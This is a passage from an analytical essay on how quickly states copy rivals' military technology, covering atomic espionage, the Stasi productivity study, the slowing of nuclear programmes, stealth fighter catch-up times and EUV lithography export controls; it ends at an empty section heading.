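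Stalin expected the Americans to try to intimidate him with the bomb, and he took a hard line to show that they could not. In 1948, while the United States still had a monopoly, he blockaded the western sectors of Berlin. The monopoly thus helped American diplomacy less than one might expect. It may still have deterred more dangerous Soviet moves, but this is hard to establish because there is little evidence of why a war did not happen. The United States could have gained more from those four years if it had had a larger arsenal or been willing to start a war.

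### Does espionage work in general?

The atomic spies are unusual because their target was so valuable and a few people had access to most of it. The best-known official claims about the later Cold War are in the CIA's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), an unclassified report on Soviet spying and illegal purchases. The CIA claimed that over 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year benefited from Western documents and equipment in the early 1980s. For example, it claimed that documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved Soviet designers about five years.

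These claims should be discounted somewhat. A project could count as benefiting even if the Western material saved it only a few weeks. The estimates of time saved came from Soviet officials, who had reason to make their acquisitions look useful, and the American government published them while arguing for stricter export controls. A saving of five years also doesn't tell us how far behind the Soviet Union remained. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Industrial Espionage* (2017) argues that the Soviet Union continually struggled to use what it stole and that acquisitions often led to technical dead ends.

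The most careful measurement comes from East Germany, whose secret police, the Stasi, ran a large network of informants in Western companies. The Stasi's database of scientific and technical intelligence survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) uses it to estimate how much spying helped the East German economy between 1970 and 1989. The database lists 189,725 pieces of information, each with a date, a source and keywords. Glitz and Meyersson assigned 151,627 of these to 16 sectors, such as chemicals and electronics, by matching common keywords to industries.

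For each sector, they compared the inflow of information with later changes in the gap in total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used. In simplified form, their equation is

change in gap(j, t to t+3) = −0.049 × inflow(j, t) + controls + error

where the gap is the logarithm of West German productivity in sector j divided by East German productivity. The inflow is the number of items received in the previous three years per million euros of East German output. The controls include the initial gap, differences in patenting, and a constant for each sector and each period. A typical difference in inflow, one standard deviation, was 1.4 items per million euros. An increase of that size went with a gap about 6.9 percentage points smaller three years later, since 1.4 × 0.049 is about 0.069.

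The Stasi may have chosen its targets in a way that distorts the result. If it spied most where West Germany was advancing fastest, the estimate would be too small, and if it picked sectors that were about to catch up anyway, the estimate would be too large. Glitz and Meyersson therefore ran two tests using variation in the inflow of information that the Stasi did not choose at the time. One used only informants already active in 1970, and the coefficient grew to −0.066. The other used the loss of productive informants, who might have retired, changed jobs or come close to discovery, and the coefficient grew to −0.121. They also found that the same inflows did not predict a narrowing of West Germany's productivity gaps with 18 other countries, which did not receive the information. These checks make a causal reading fairly convincing, although West German counterintelligence could have affected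 which informants stopped.

In the final version of their study, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) conclude that without espionage, East German productivity relative to West German would have been 13.3 per cent lower by the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) describes the same result as a gain of about 15 per cent, worth roughly 10 billion euros a year. The final estimates are somewhat larger than those of 2017. According to ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022), one standard deviation more espionage narrowed the productivity gap by 7.3 percentage points.

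Stasi evaluators graded 2.8 per cent of the items they assessed as "very valuable", and these produced by far the largest gains. Glitz and Meyersson could detect no effect from items of average value, which were the great majority. Items of low value also seemed to help, which is hard to explain. Espionage worked best in sectors where East Germany was already close to the West in productivity. The coefficient was −0.388 in the quarter of cases with the smallest productivity gap, and indistinguishable from zero in the quarter with the largest. This fits the Soviet bomb project, where strong physicists could understand and check what they received. It also implies that theft may help a near rival considerably more than it helped East Germany on average.

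Even so, East Germany did not catch up, and in the fast-moving field of computers and electronics it fell further behind. Two thirds of the classified items concerned that sector, but West Germany's productivity advantage there grew from 376 per cent in 1972 to 416 per cent in 1989. The 2017 study estimates that the advantage would have reached 562 per cent without spying.

East German sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents, probably because firms relied on the Stasi instead of doing their own research. In the 2017 estimates, this lost research offsets about a quarter of the gross benefit of spying. OODA Loop quotes Meyersson, who calls espionage "a way to keep up" and not a strategy for becoming a world leader.

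The Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* notes that results from a planned economy under a trade embargo may not apply to today's market economies, and that spying technology has changed. The study measures productivity, so we cannot convert its results directly into months of catch-up time for a weapon.

### Later nuclear programmes took longer

If a technology becomes easier to copy as the science behind it gets older, later nuclear programmes should have been faster than early ones. Many experts expected this. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling predicted that within ten or fifteen years even comparatively non-industrial countries would not find it difficult to make nuclear bombs. In 2009 Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of the American weapons programme, wrote that any well-industrialised country with enough determination could build a bomb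 in under three years.

The political scientist Jacques Hymans found the opposite. Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), lists 17 countries whose leaders decided to build a bomb. For each, he counts the years from that decision to the first successful test, to usable weapons without a test, or to abandonment. The successful projects were as follows:

| Started before 1970 | Years | Started since 1970 | Years |
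|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1942 | 3 | Pakistan, 1972 | 18 |
| Soviet Union, 1945 | 4 | South Africa, 1974 | 5 |
| Britain, 1946 | 6 | North Korea, 1980 | 29 |
| France, 1954 | 6 | | |
| China, 1955 | 9 | | |
| Israel, 1958 | 15 | | |
| India, 1964 | 10 | | |

All seven projects from before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Only three of the ten since then succeeded, taking about 17 years on average. Libya, South Korea, Yugoslavia, Brazil, Iraq and Syria gave up, and Iran's project, which Hymans dates from 1985, was still unfinished when he wrote.

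The 17-year average is fragile because it rests on only three cases, and without North Korea it falls to under 12 years. But it also leaves out unfinished projects, which hides part of the slowdown. Six of the seven early projects succeeded within ten years, compared with one of the ten later ones. Hymans acknowledges that the dates are uncertain because governments hide such projects, but says that other lists show the same trend.

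Hymans blames bad management. A bomb requires thousands of scientists and engineers to cooperate, report problems honestly and care about the result, which they do best when their superiors leave technical decisions to them. Stalin's police state largely let its physicists make those decisions. *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (Hymans, 2013) distinguishes states whose officials follow rules and expertise from states run by a "big man" who can interfere in anything. Most of the later projects were in the second kind of state.

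Hymans's best example in *Botching the Bomb* (2012) is Iraq, which spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s without producing any weapons-grade uranium. He writes that in 1987 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, who had taken over the program, asked how long the team would need to get its first gas centrifuge running. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it. The head of the team thought it would take two years but was afraid to say more than one. Kamel gave him 45 days, and in the rush the expensive rotor cracked on its first test. Libya did even worse, despite foreign help. In 1997 it bought a complete kit for a centrifuge plant from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and in 2003 inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates.

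China looks like a counterexample because it succeeded in nine years even though it was poor and Mao's rule was highly political. Hymans replies that the general in charge, Nie Rongzhen, protected the experts from politics. The project finished three years ahead of schedule and two years before the Cultural Revolution, which would probably have wrecked it. China also had substantial Soviet help until 1960, so good management may not fully explain its success.

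One rival explanation for the slowdown is that export controls and inspections became stricter after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. In *Jacques E. C. Hymans*, an interview for The Diplomat (Keck, 2012), Hymans argues that they played some part but cannot be the main cause, because they were weak until the early 1990s, when the slowdown was already at least twenty years old. Iraq, for example, concealed most of its programme throughout the 1980s. This is a strong argument against inspections as the main cause, but a weaker one against American pressure on particular countries. South Korea depended on the United States for its defence, and American threats did much to end its project in the 1970s. Mismanagement is a poor explanation for that failure, because South Korea had capable engineers and a rapidly growing industry.

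Military attacks and sabotage probably delayed some programmes. An Israeli air raid destroyed Syria's suspected reactor in 2007, and the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges in 2010. But Hymans thinks Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 backfired, because it united Iraq's scientists behind Saddam and turned a vague ambition into a dedicated project. Most of the long delays began before any attack.

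The later countries may have been weaker. Hymans finds that money was not the obstacle, since the countries that built the bomb had an average income per head of $3,773 at the start, in 1990 prices, compared with $5,520 for those that failed. But weakness could still be the explanation, because a country can be rich from oil, as Libya was, without having the engineers, toolmakers and chemical plants that a bomb requires. Weak industry and bad management usually occur together, and Hymans admits that the quality of institutions is hard to measure. A programme may also be judged badly managed because it failed.

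Some governments may also have been slow on purpose. A state can hedge by developing enrichment or reactors but stopping short of a bomb, which gives it some of the benefits at less risk. Hymans leaves out countries that only explored the option, such as Sweden and Taiwan, and he notes that France built its bomb in six years even though several of its prime ministers were half-hearted about the project. Iran is harder to classify because its long timeline may include years when it was not trying to finish a bomb. American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that it had halted its weapons work in 2003.

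Hymans's figures measure how long a project took from the decision to start, whereas a catch-up time also includes any delay before that decision. They also mostly concern countries far behind the leaders, so the increase from seven years to 17 does not show that great powers now copy each other more slowly. The increase is still evidence against the idea that old, widely published science makes a weapon quick to copy. Pakistan had centrifuge designs that Khan had taken from a European consortium, and it still took 18 years by Hymans's count. The Soviet Union started with less public knowledge and finished in four, with an established community of physicists, hundreds of thousands of workers and a government willing to spend almost anything.

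## Jet and stealth fighters

Jet fighters can show whether great powers have become quicker or slower at copying one kind of weapon, because a few countries have built one generation after another since 1944, mostly to counter each other's. The nuclear dates can't show this, because a country builds its first atomic bomb only once. Over the generations of jet fighters, the catch-up time rose from under a year to ten years or more. Andrea and Mauro Gilli, whose comparison of the dreadnought with the stealth fighter was disputed by Farley, think that growing complexity has made weapons harder to copy. Chinese progress since 2019 has weakened their main example, but the dates of earlier fighters support their theory fairly well.

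### Five generations

Hariri and Wingender date the first adoption of the five generations of jet fighter to 1944, 1954, 1960, 1972 and 2005. The table pairs each year with the aircraft that best fits it and the first comparable aircraft that a rival built for itself.

| Generation | Leader | In service | First follower | In service | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: jet engine | Germany, Me 262 | 1944 | Britain, Meteor | 1944 | Under 1 year |
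| Second: supersonic in level flight | United States, F-100 | 1954 | Soviet Union, MiG-19 | 1955 | 1 year |
| Third: large radar, missiles that reach beyond sight | United States, F-4 | 1960 | Soviet Union, MiG-23 | 1970 | 10 years |
| Fourth: agile, with radar that can pick out low-flying targets | United States, F-14 | 1972 | Soviet Union, MiG-29 | 1983 | 11 years |
| Fifth: stealth | United States, F-22 | 2005 | China, J-20 | 2017 | 12 years, or unfinished |

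The Soviet Union was behind Germany and Britain in jet fighters in 1944, and trade helped it catch up. In 1946 the British government let Rolls-Royce sell jet engines to the Soviets. Soviet engineers copied one and used the copy in the MiG-15, which entered service in 1949, the same year as the American F-86.

The ten years in the third row are the least certain figure. The Soviet MiG-21 of 1959 was about as fast as the F-4, but it was a small aircraft with a weak radar and short-range missiles, so it could not do the F-4's main job. Anyone who still considers the two comparable would say there was no lag. The fourth row is more certain. Its 1972 date is when the US Navy received its first F-14s for training. Measuring from the F-15 in 1975 to the MiG-29 gives a lag of eight years, and measuring from the F-14 to the Soviet Su-27 of 1985 gives 13.

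Most of the increase came between the second and third generations, when the leader and the follower were the same two countries and both were spending heavily. This makes it better evidence than the fifth row, where some of the lag is due to politics. The Soviet Union, the country most likely to copy the F-22, collapsed in 1991, and Russia received its first production stealth fighter, the Su-57, only in 2020. China followed first instead, from a much weaker start. The previous two lags may also partly reflect Soviet choices, since the Soviet Union relied more than the United States did on ground-based missiles for air defence.

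Soviet engineers could still copy a small weapon quickly. In 1958 a Chinese fighter returned from a battle near Taiwan with an unexploded American Sidewinder missile stuck in it, and the Soviet Union had its own version in service within about three years. At that time it needed a decade to match a whole aircraft, which suggests that the hard part was making all the components work together.

### What counts as matching stealth

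A radar finds an aircraft by sending out radio waves and detecting the echo. Designers of stealth aircraft shape them to reflect the waves away from the radar and coat them with materials that absorb the rest. Engineers measure the remaining echo by the radar cross-section σ, an area that is larger for aircraft that are easier to see. The distance R at which a given radar can detect an aircraft follows the rule

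R = k·σ^(1/4)

where k depends on the radar. To halve the distance, designers must cut the cross-section to a sixteenth.

The first stealth aircraft to enter service was the American F-117, a light bomber that the US Air Force called a fighter. According to Gillis in The Diplomat, its radar cross-section was about that of a golf ball, and the F-22's is about that of a metal marble. If the comparison is literal, the marble has about a seventh of the golf ball's area, so a radar would detect the F-22 at roughly 60 per cent of the distance at which it would detect the F-117.

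The catch-up time for stealth depends heavily on which of these aircraft it is counted from. In *Slowing Military Change*, a study for the US Army War College, Alach (2008) has the F-117 operational by 1983. China's J-20 followed 34 years later, nearly three times its lag behind the F-22. In another article in The Diplomat, the Gillis date the F-117's entry into service to 1987, which gives 30 years. Counting from the 1991 Gulf War, when the F-117 first showed its capabilities in a major war, gives 26. The end date is less uncertain. *Цифри вражають*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, puts the J-20's entry into service at the end of 2016, a few months earlier than the Gillis do.

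Twelve years is the better figure for a stealth fighter, because the F-117 had no radar and could not fight other aircraft. The longer figures measure how long stealth itself took to spread. They also include several years when the United States kept the F-117 secret, and more when neither Russia nor China could afford a serious response.

The Gillis do not accept that the J-20 counts as catching up. They compare it with the F-117 and find it better in some ways, such as manoeuvrability, and worse in others. They argue that coming second may be worth little in a contest over who sees whom first. Suppose that a radar detects an F-22 at 30 kilometres, and that the J-20's radar cross-section is ten times the F-22's and an older fighter's is 10,000 times the F-22's. The same radar would then detect the J-20 at 53 kilometres and the older fighter at 300. With these invented figures, the J-20 would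 lose most duels with an F-22 but would still be far harder to find than the older fighter, which is what matters for attacking ships or tanker aircraft.

The National Interest's *China’s New Sixth-Generation Fighter Jet Matters* argues that Chinese doctrine does not require the J-20 to clear the sky of American aircraft. If so, China may have what it needs without having matched the F-22. Whether it has caught up is still disputed.

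### Why the Gillis think copying has become harder

Gilli and Gilli argue that states' enormous spending on inventing their own weapons suggests something is wrong with the common view that copying is cheap and easy, since states could otherwise wait and copy what others invent. In their account, a follower gains from coming second only if it can turn foreign designs into working weapons without first building a new industry, and if the leader's know-how reaches it before the weapon is obsolete. They argue that both conditions held for industrial powers around 1900, but that complexity has since undermined them.

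A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Components can interfere with one another, for example by giving off heat or jamming signals. The work of fitting them together can grow much faster than their number, because n components form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or about 125,000 for 500 components and 45 billion for 300,000. Most pairs never interact, so the real number of possible conflicts is far smaller.

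Software grew even faster. The Gillis count about 1,000 lines of code in the F-4, 1.7 million in the F-22 and 5.6 million in the F-35, the newer and more numerous American stealth fighter. Software on modern fighters controls everything from the radar to the pilot's oxygen. Parts also have to be made more precisely. In a modern jet engine, a tenth of a millimetre in the gap around a rotating part can matter, and three screws protruding by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil an aircraft's stealth.

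These demands raise the entry barrier. Civilian factories could once switch to weapons with little trouble. Rolls-Royce, for example, was delivering a very good aircraft engine within a year of starting to make them in the First World War. Since the Second World War, makers of military jet engines have used machine tools more precise than any commercial firm has or needs. The Gillis describe how the Soviet Union learned from the John Walker spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but had no milling machines accurate enough to make them. In the early 1980s, however, a subsidiary of the Japanese firm Toshiba illegally sold the Soviet Union suitable machines, and later Soviet submarines were quieter. This fits the Gillis' theory less well, because the stolen knowledge and the imported machines together seem to have made the quieter submarines possible.

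The second half of the argument is about tacit knowledge. Around 1900 an inventor could often understand a whole machine and explain it to others. About 50 engineers designed the F-117, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, and each knew only a fraction of it. An organisation can even lose the ability to make something it has made before. The US government needed more of a secret material, code-named Fogbank, to refurbish nuclear warheads, but it had kept few records and most of the experts had left. Making the material again took ten years and more than $90 million.

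Alach notes that the central processor of the F-22 of 2005 had about 300 megabytes of memory, less than an ordinary desktop computer of that year. A follower could therefore buy better computers than the leader was flying. This supports the argument that civilian technology closes gaps, but only for hardware. The follower would still have to write the 1.7 million lines of code and make them work with its own radar, engines and controls.

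### The German and Chinese cases

The Gillis test their theory on Germany's response to the dreadnought and China's response to the F-22. They chose China because conditions there should favour the common view. China's economy grew by about 3,100 per cent between 1991 and 2017, while Germany's grew by 88 per cent between 1890 and 1916. China's military budget rose tenfold, while Germany's doubled. China also hosted foreign aerospace firms and had no land war to prepare for.

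Germany, by contrast, neglected the technology it needed. Until 1910 its navy designed its aiming instruments for battles at about 6,000 yards. Germany still matched the dreadnought within a few years, and the Gillis credit civilian industry for much of its success in armour, shells and rangefinders. They cite a count in which 2.45 per cent of British shells and 2.3 per cent of German shells hit at Jutland.

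China had much more help. It had access to Rolls-Royce engines in the 1970s, Israeli know-how in the 1980s, American F-16s through Pakistan, and a Russian licence to build the Su-27. In 1999 Serbia shot down an F-117, and China obtained it for study. According to the Gillis, Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers between 2007 and 2011, including designs of American stealth fighters.

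The Gillis conclude that the J-20 was still inferior in early 2019. It has small extra wings near the nose, which increase its radar echo from the front, and its sides and rear are easier to detect. Its engines could not keep it supersonic without afterburners, which burn extra fuel and make the aircraft easier to detect. China spent about $22 billion on military jet engines between 2010 and 2015, but in 2015 the engine it intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test. The engines in China's copy of the Su-27 at one point needed an overhaul every 30 hours, while the Russian engines lasted 400 hours.

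Some of this evidence is thin. Much of the account of the engines comes from anonymous sources, and the Gillis had little information on the J-20's radar and sensor software. They inferred that this software was poor from reports of trouble with the simpler flight-control software. They also say that each J-20 cost China only 14 to 20 per cent less than an F-22, but the prices they quote, $100 to $120 million for the J-20 and $143 million for the F-22, imply a saving of 16 to 30 per cent.

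Their evidence on time is more persuasive, because it does not depend on how good the J-20 is. China started its programme in the late 1990s and put the aircraft into service about 20 years later. By Alach's count, the United States took 24 years to develop the F-22 from its first requirements in 1981, so coming second saved China only a few years. But when China started, its industry had experience only with Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. It advanced about three generations in the time the United States took to advance one, which is hard to explain if foreign technology was of little use.

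Two further examples are meant to show that even advanced countries struggle. The F-2, a fighter that Japan developed with the United States from the F-16, cost at least twice as much as the F-16 and was no better. The US Air Force estimated in 2017 that restarting production of the F-22, which had ended in 2011, would cost $10 billion. Both examples concern money more than time. Japan built fewer than 100 F-2s, so each carried a large share of the development cost, and the $10 billion figure doesn't indicate how long restarting F-22 production would have taken.

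### What stolen designs are worth

In an interview with Franz-Stefan Gady of The Diplomat, Mauro Gilli says that having foreign designs is much better than not having them, but that people exaggerate how much they help. Stolen files may be out of date, leave out how to make the materials, or contain instructions that make no sense to anyone who was not involved in the original work. A copied part may also fail because of the parts around it, for instance if two metals in contact corrode each other.

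An opinion piece in The Washington Post gives the example of the Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner. Soviet agents obtained its blueprints, but Soviet metallurgy was not good enough to make full use of them. The Soviet airliner flew first, at the end of 1968, two months before the Concorde, but it carried passengers for only seven months, compared with the Concorde's 27 years. Measuring catch-up times by first flights would therefore have put the Soviet Union ahead.

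The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023) reports warnings from American experts that espionage made the J-20 more advanced. This is compatible with the Gillis' argument, since theft can improve an aircraft without making it equal to the original. Neither the warnings nor the Gillis' article estimates how many years espionage saved, as Holloway did for the Soviet bomb. The study of the Stasi found that stolen information helped most in sectors already close to the frontier. If that holds for aircraft, the files China took before 2011 may have become more useful as its industry improved, and a judgement made in 2019 would miss part of the benefit.

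In 1962 a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, published a method for calculating how radio waves scatter from the edges of an object. The Soviet Union made little use of it, but engineers at the American firm Lockheed read a translation and used the method in the program they wrote to design the F-117. Publication therefore helped the country that went on to lead in stealth, as Haussner's patent had helped France develop the French 75. American professors have published more on stealth since the 1980s, but the Gillis point out in The Diplomat that stealth still spread very slowly.

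### The dispute with Horowitz

The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh replied to the Gillis in *Correspondence* (2019), an exchange in International Security, which had published the original article. The Gillis had quoted Horowitz as an example of a scholar who thinks that specific technologies are not difficult to copy. Horowitz had already proposed a different theory in his book *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), which Brow uses as a framework. In this theory, the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how far armed forces must reorganise to use it, so a state that has the money and can reorganise its forces enough can adopt it.

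The two theories differ on what would hold back a rich and determined follower. In Horowitz's theory, China should be able to obtain the aircraft but may have trouble changing its air force to use it well. In the Gillis' theory, China should have trouble making the aircraft at all, however much it spends. Mauro Gilli told Gady that the most common objection to the article was that a state with enough political will finds a way. He answered that some production techniques take decades of practice, and that China had worked on this type of engine since the 1980s.

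The engine is good evidence for the Gillis, because money and will were both plentiful. A more recent American assessment fits Horowitz better. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) describes a US Air Force analysis by Major Derek Ecklebe, which finds that Chinese writers treat advanced technology as the basis of American stealth. He argues that the American advantage comes from using stealth as one part of a coordinated air campaign. If he is right, China would still be behind even with an aircraft as good as the F-22. But he works for the air force whose methods he praises, and China has fought no war that could test his claim. Both theories can be true, since a follower may first struggle to build a weapon and then to use it.

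### The J-20 since 2019

China has since built more J-20s than most people would have predicted from the Gillis' article. OKDIARIO's *China ya produce más cazas furtivos que Estados Unidos y Rusia juntos* cites Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, who estimates that production rose from about 20 aircraft a year in 2020 to about 120 by the end of 2025. RUSI put the number in service in 2025 at about 300. Business Standard's *How many stealth jets does China really have?* cites the researcher Andreas Rupprecht, who estimates that about 500 had been delivered by mid-2026.

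The higher figure may be somewhat too high. One version assumes 18 brigades of 28 aircraft, or 504 in all. By June 2026 observers had identified 14 combat brigades, which would have 392 aircraft at that strength, as well as three training units. Observers had also linked a serial number seen in September 2025 to the 300th aircraft, and nine more months of production at 120 a year would bring the total to 390. But newer aircraft may already have been built when that one was seen. A total between 400 and 500 seems likely.

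Either figure is more than twice the American F-22 fleet. That fleet had 186 aircraft in April 2019, according to the Mitchell Institute (2019), an American air power think tank. The United States still has more stealth fighters overall. Its air force received its 500th F-35A in July 2025, and Lockheed delivered 191 F-35s of all types that year, though many of those went to allies.

The engines have improved too, but less clearly. Chinese WS-10 engines have replaced the Russian ones, though an anonymous insider quoted by Warrior Maven said that the Chinese air force was not satisfied with the modified WS-10. The more powerful WS-15 has appeared on some prototypes, but nobody outside China knows reliably how many production aircraft have it. The same insider said that Russia would sell more engines only if China also bought Su-35 fighters, whose electronics he thought worse than those on Chinese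 aircraft. That condition could also explain why China bought 24 Su-35s in 2016, which the Gillis present as a sign that it could not build a comparable aircraft.

These developments count against the strongest reading of the Gillis' article, that China would remain unable to build a modern fighter without Russian engines. They are weaker evidence against its main claim, that copying has become slow, because the J-20's intended engine was still not clearly in widespread use nine years after the aircraft entered service, and production numbers don't measure radar cross-section or software. The Gillis also wrote that they did not think China was bound to fail, only that it could not catch up cheaply and quickly.

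### How leads in radar and stealth ended

Brow, a US Air Force officer, compares how long countries kept their lead in early-warning radar, atomic weapons and stealth. He looks at four conditions: political rivalry, scientific and industrial capacity, secrecy, and how well a country fitted the technology into its forces. The lead was shortest for radar, longer for atomic weapons and longest for stealth.

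Germans discovered the principle of radar and built the first working device, which Christian Hülsmeyer demonstrated on the Rhine in 1904. But Britain got more out of radar in 1940, because it had linked its stations to control rooms that directed fighters towards incoming bombers. Germany had good radars by then but no comparable system. A country can thus lead in using a technology that another country invented, as Germany did with tanks in the same year.

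Brow dates the end of the American lead in stealth to 2002, based on countermeasures rather than a rival stealth aircraft. Counting from the F-117 in 1983, the lead lasted 19 years by this measure, compared with 34 years until the J-20. Brow's end point is useful for judging how long the United States could rely on stealth, since a defender can weaken the advantage with better radars and tactics, as Serbia did in 1999. But it doesn't measure catch-up, because Serbia still could not build a stealth aircraft. The choice of end point would also change the length of many other leads. Most discussions of the atomic bomb, for example, end the American lead with the Soviet test rather than with Soviet air defences. Brow's ranking therefore partly compares different events, though stealth has the longest lead with either end point.

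The political context also differed. Germany and Britain were preparing for war with each other, and the Soviet Union made the bomb its first priority. The United States developed stealth to fight the Soviet Union, which collapsed within a decade of the F-117 entering service, but used it against much weaker countries. Together with precision-guided bombs, the F-117 let the United States hit defended targets in Baghdad from the first night of the 1991 Gulf War. The F-22's lead over other fighters has mattered less in practice, because no country has sent fighters to challenge it. The F-22 had no air-to-air kills until February 2023, when one shot down a Chinese balloon.

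### When the leader slows down

Complexity also slows the leader. Alach compares how long American fighters took from first concept or requirements to service:

| Aircraft | In service | Years of development |
|---|---|---|
| P-26 | 1933 | 2 |
| P-51 | 1942 | 2 |
| F-86 | 1949 | 5 |
| F-104 | 1956 | 4 |
| F-4 | 1961 | 8 |
| F-15 | 1975 | 10 |
| F-22 | 2005 | 24 |

The improvement from each aircraft to the next also shrank by some measures. Top speed nearly tripled between 1945 and 1956, but American fighters have not become faster since the F-15. Alach finds similar delays in tanks. Soviet designers produced prototypes of the T-62, T-64 and T-72 at five-year intervals, then took nine years to reach the T-80 and another 12 to reach the T-90. The T-90 entered service in 1993, and by 2008 Russia had not fielded a newer tank.

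Speed and range are poor measures of a stealth fighter, whose designers gave up some of both to make it hard to detect. Alach acknowledges that electronics improved quickly, though he thinks they followed the civilian market. His evidence on performance is therefore open to doubt, but the dates alone show that new generations arrive less often. One reason is surely the end of the Cold War, which removed the rival the F-22 was meant to fight.

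These dates qualify the Gillis' theory. The Soviet Union took 10 years to match the F-4, which had taken the United States eight years to develop. China's J-20 entered service 12 years after the F-22, which had taken the United States 24 years to develop. The lag grew by two years but fell from 125% to 50% of the American development time. Complexity seems to have slowed both inventing and copying, and it may have slowed inventing more.

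A slower leader gives followers a better chance to close the gap. Suppose a follower is 12 years behind and advances one and a half times as fast as the leader. It gains half a year annually and catches up in 24 years. If the leader stops advancing, the follower catches up in eight. Fighter generations show the same effect. The Soviet Union lacked an equal of the F-4 for 10 of the 12 years before the next American generation arrived. It lacked an equal of the F-14 for 11 of the 33 years before the F-22.

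The United States slowed down but did not stop, and its F-35 entered service in 2015. But the country had ended F-22 production in 2011, and Andrea Gilli told Gady that this kind of experience fades quickly when nobody uses it.

In December 2024, people in Chengdu and Shenyang photographed two new tailless Chinese combat aircraft, apparently sixth-generation prototypes. Business Standard reported in July 2026 that China was still testing several such prototypes. The US Air Force chose Boeing in March 2025 to build its own sixth-generation fighter, the F-47, and said later that year that it expected the production design to fly for the first time in 2028.

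China is not necessarily ahead. American experimental aircraft for the programme had flown in secret from 2019, and a prototype can be many years from service. The F-22 entered service 15 years after its prototype first flew. The National Interest gives 2035 as the supposed date for the Chinese aircraft and doubts that it will be as advanced as its designers suggest. But the two countries are now developing the same generation at about the same time, which last happened between close rivals in the 1950s. The lag could well be shorter than 12 years whichever country fields its aircraft first, and the United States could be the follower.

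## Machines for making advanced chips

Stealth fighters have no civilian buyers, which may help explain why they spread so slowly. Private firms developed extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print chip patterns with very short-wave light, to make phone and computer chips. If dual-use industry speeds diffusion, these machines should have spread much faster than stealth fighters. Chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea did get them almost at once, because the Dutch firm ASML sold them, but more than seven years after the first EUV-made chips went on sale, nobody else has built a comparable machine.

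### Printing with mirrors

Chipmakers build a chip in dozens of layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer they coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project the circuit pattern onto it, and etch the pattern into the material underneath. The finest line that a machine can print in one exposure has a width of

w = k·λ/NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k depends on the process and is rarely much below 0.3. The best older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light of 193 nanometres, with a layer of water between lens and wafer that raises NA to 1.35, so their finest lines are about 43 nanometres wide. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Even with an NA of only 0.33, it can print lines of about 12.

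Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. To make the light, a laser hits drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second and turns them into plasma. Each mirror absorbs about 30 per cent of the light that reaches it, so about 2 per cent is left after 11 reflections (0.7 to the power of 11). The source must be very powerful, or the machine prints too few wafers an hour to pay for itself. The Tom's Hardware article *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* gives the power of ASML's sources as about 10 watts for demonstration equipment in 2007, 11 watts for early machines in 2012, and 250 watts for the commercial machines of 2018 and 2019.

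| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1986 | Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT reports the first images |
| 2001 | ASML has a working prototype |
| 2006 | ASML ships two research machines, to Belgium and New York |
| 2010 | ASML ships its first pre-production machine |
| 2019 | The first commercial chips go on sale |

### Why ASML is the only seller

In 1997 Intel and other American chipmakers began paying three US national laboratories to develop EUV. The US government let ASML join the work in 1999 but did not give the same access to ASML's Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon. Both later built experimental EUV machines, then gave up. They had kept pace with ASML in the previous technology, DUV. Nikon delivered a DUV machine with a water layer about two years after ASML delivered its first such machine.

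The cost of development also left little room for a second firm. Only a few chipmakers needed EUV. In 2012 the three largest, Intel, Samsung and TSMC of Taiwan, bought 23 per cent of ASML and helped pay for its research, so they had little reason to finance a competitor as well. ASML bought Cymer, the leading maker of the light source, in 2013, and later a 24.9 per cent stake in the part of the German firm Zeiss that makes the mirrors.

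As a result, no single company has all the tacit knowledge. Zeiss knows how to polish the mirrors, which take months to make, the German firm Trumpf how to build the lasers, and ASML how to make the parts work together. ASML's engineers also work inside customers' factories, where the chipmakers have learned which settings and materials give usable chips. A rival has to reproduce most of this network. That fits the Gillis' argument about complexity, although here the commercial market did as much as the engineering to concentrate the skill.

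### Closing the purchase route

China did not need to reproduce the network as long as it could buy the machine. Its largest chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), ordered one in 2018. That year the United States began pressing the Netherlands to stop such sales, and the Dutch refused to allow this one in 2019, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML told Reuters that it has never sold an EUV system to a customer in China.

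China could still buy the chips for a short time. The Chinese electronics firm Huawei was among the first customers for EUV-made processors, which TSMC manufactured for Huawei's phones in 2019. American rules ended that supply in September 2020. In 2022 the United States extended its controls to China's whole chip industry, and the Netherlands later required export licences for the more advanced DUV machines too.

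Arms sales were harder for a government to block before 1914. When Brazil wanted a dreadnought, several firms in several countries could have built one, and a government that forbade a sale would mostly have helped its competitors' shipyards. With EUV, one government's refusal was enough to stop a sale. The United States could press for that refusal because ASML's light sources came from California and its early research from American laboratories. Commercial competition had concentrated the industry, and that concentration gave governments control over who could adopt the technology.

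### What SMIC makes without EUV
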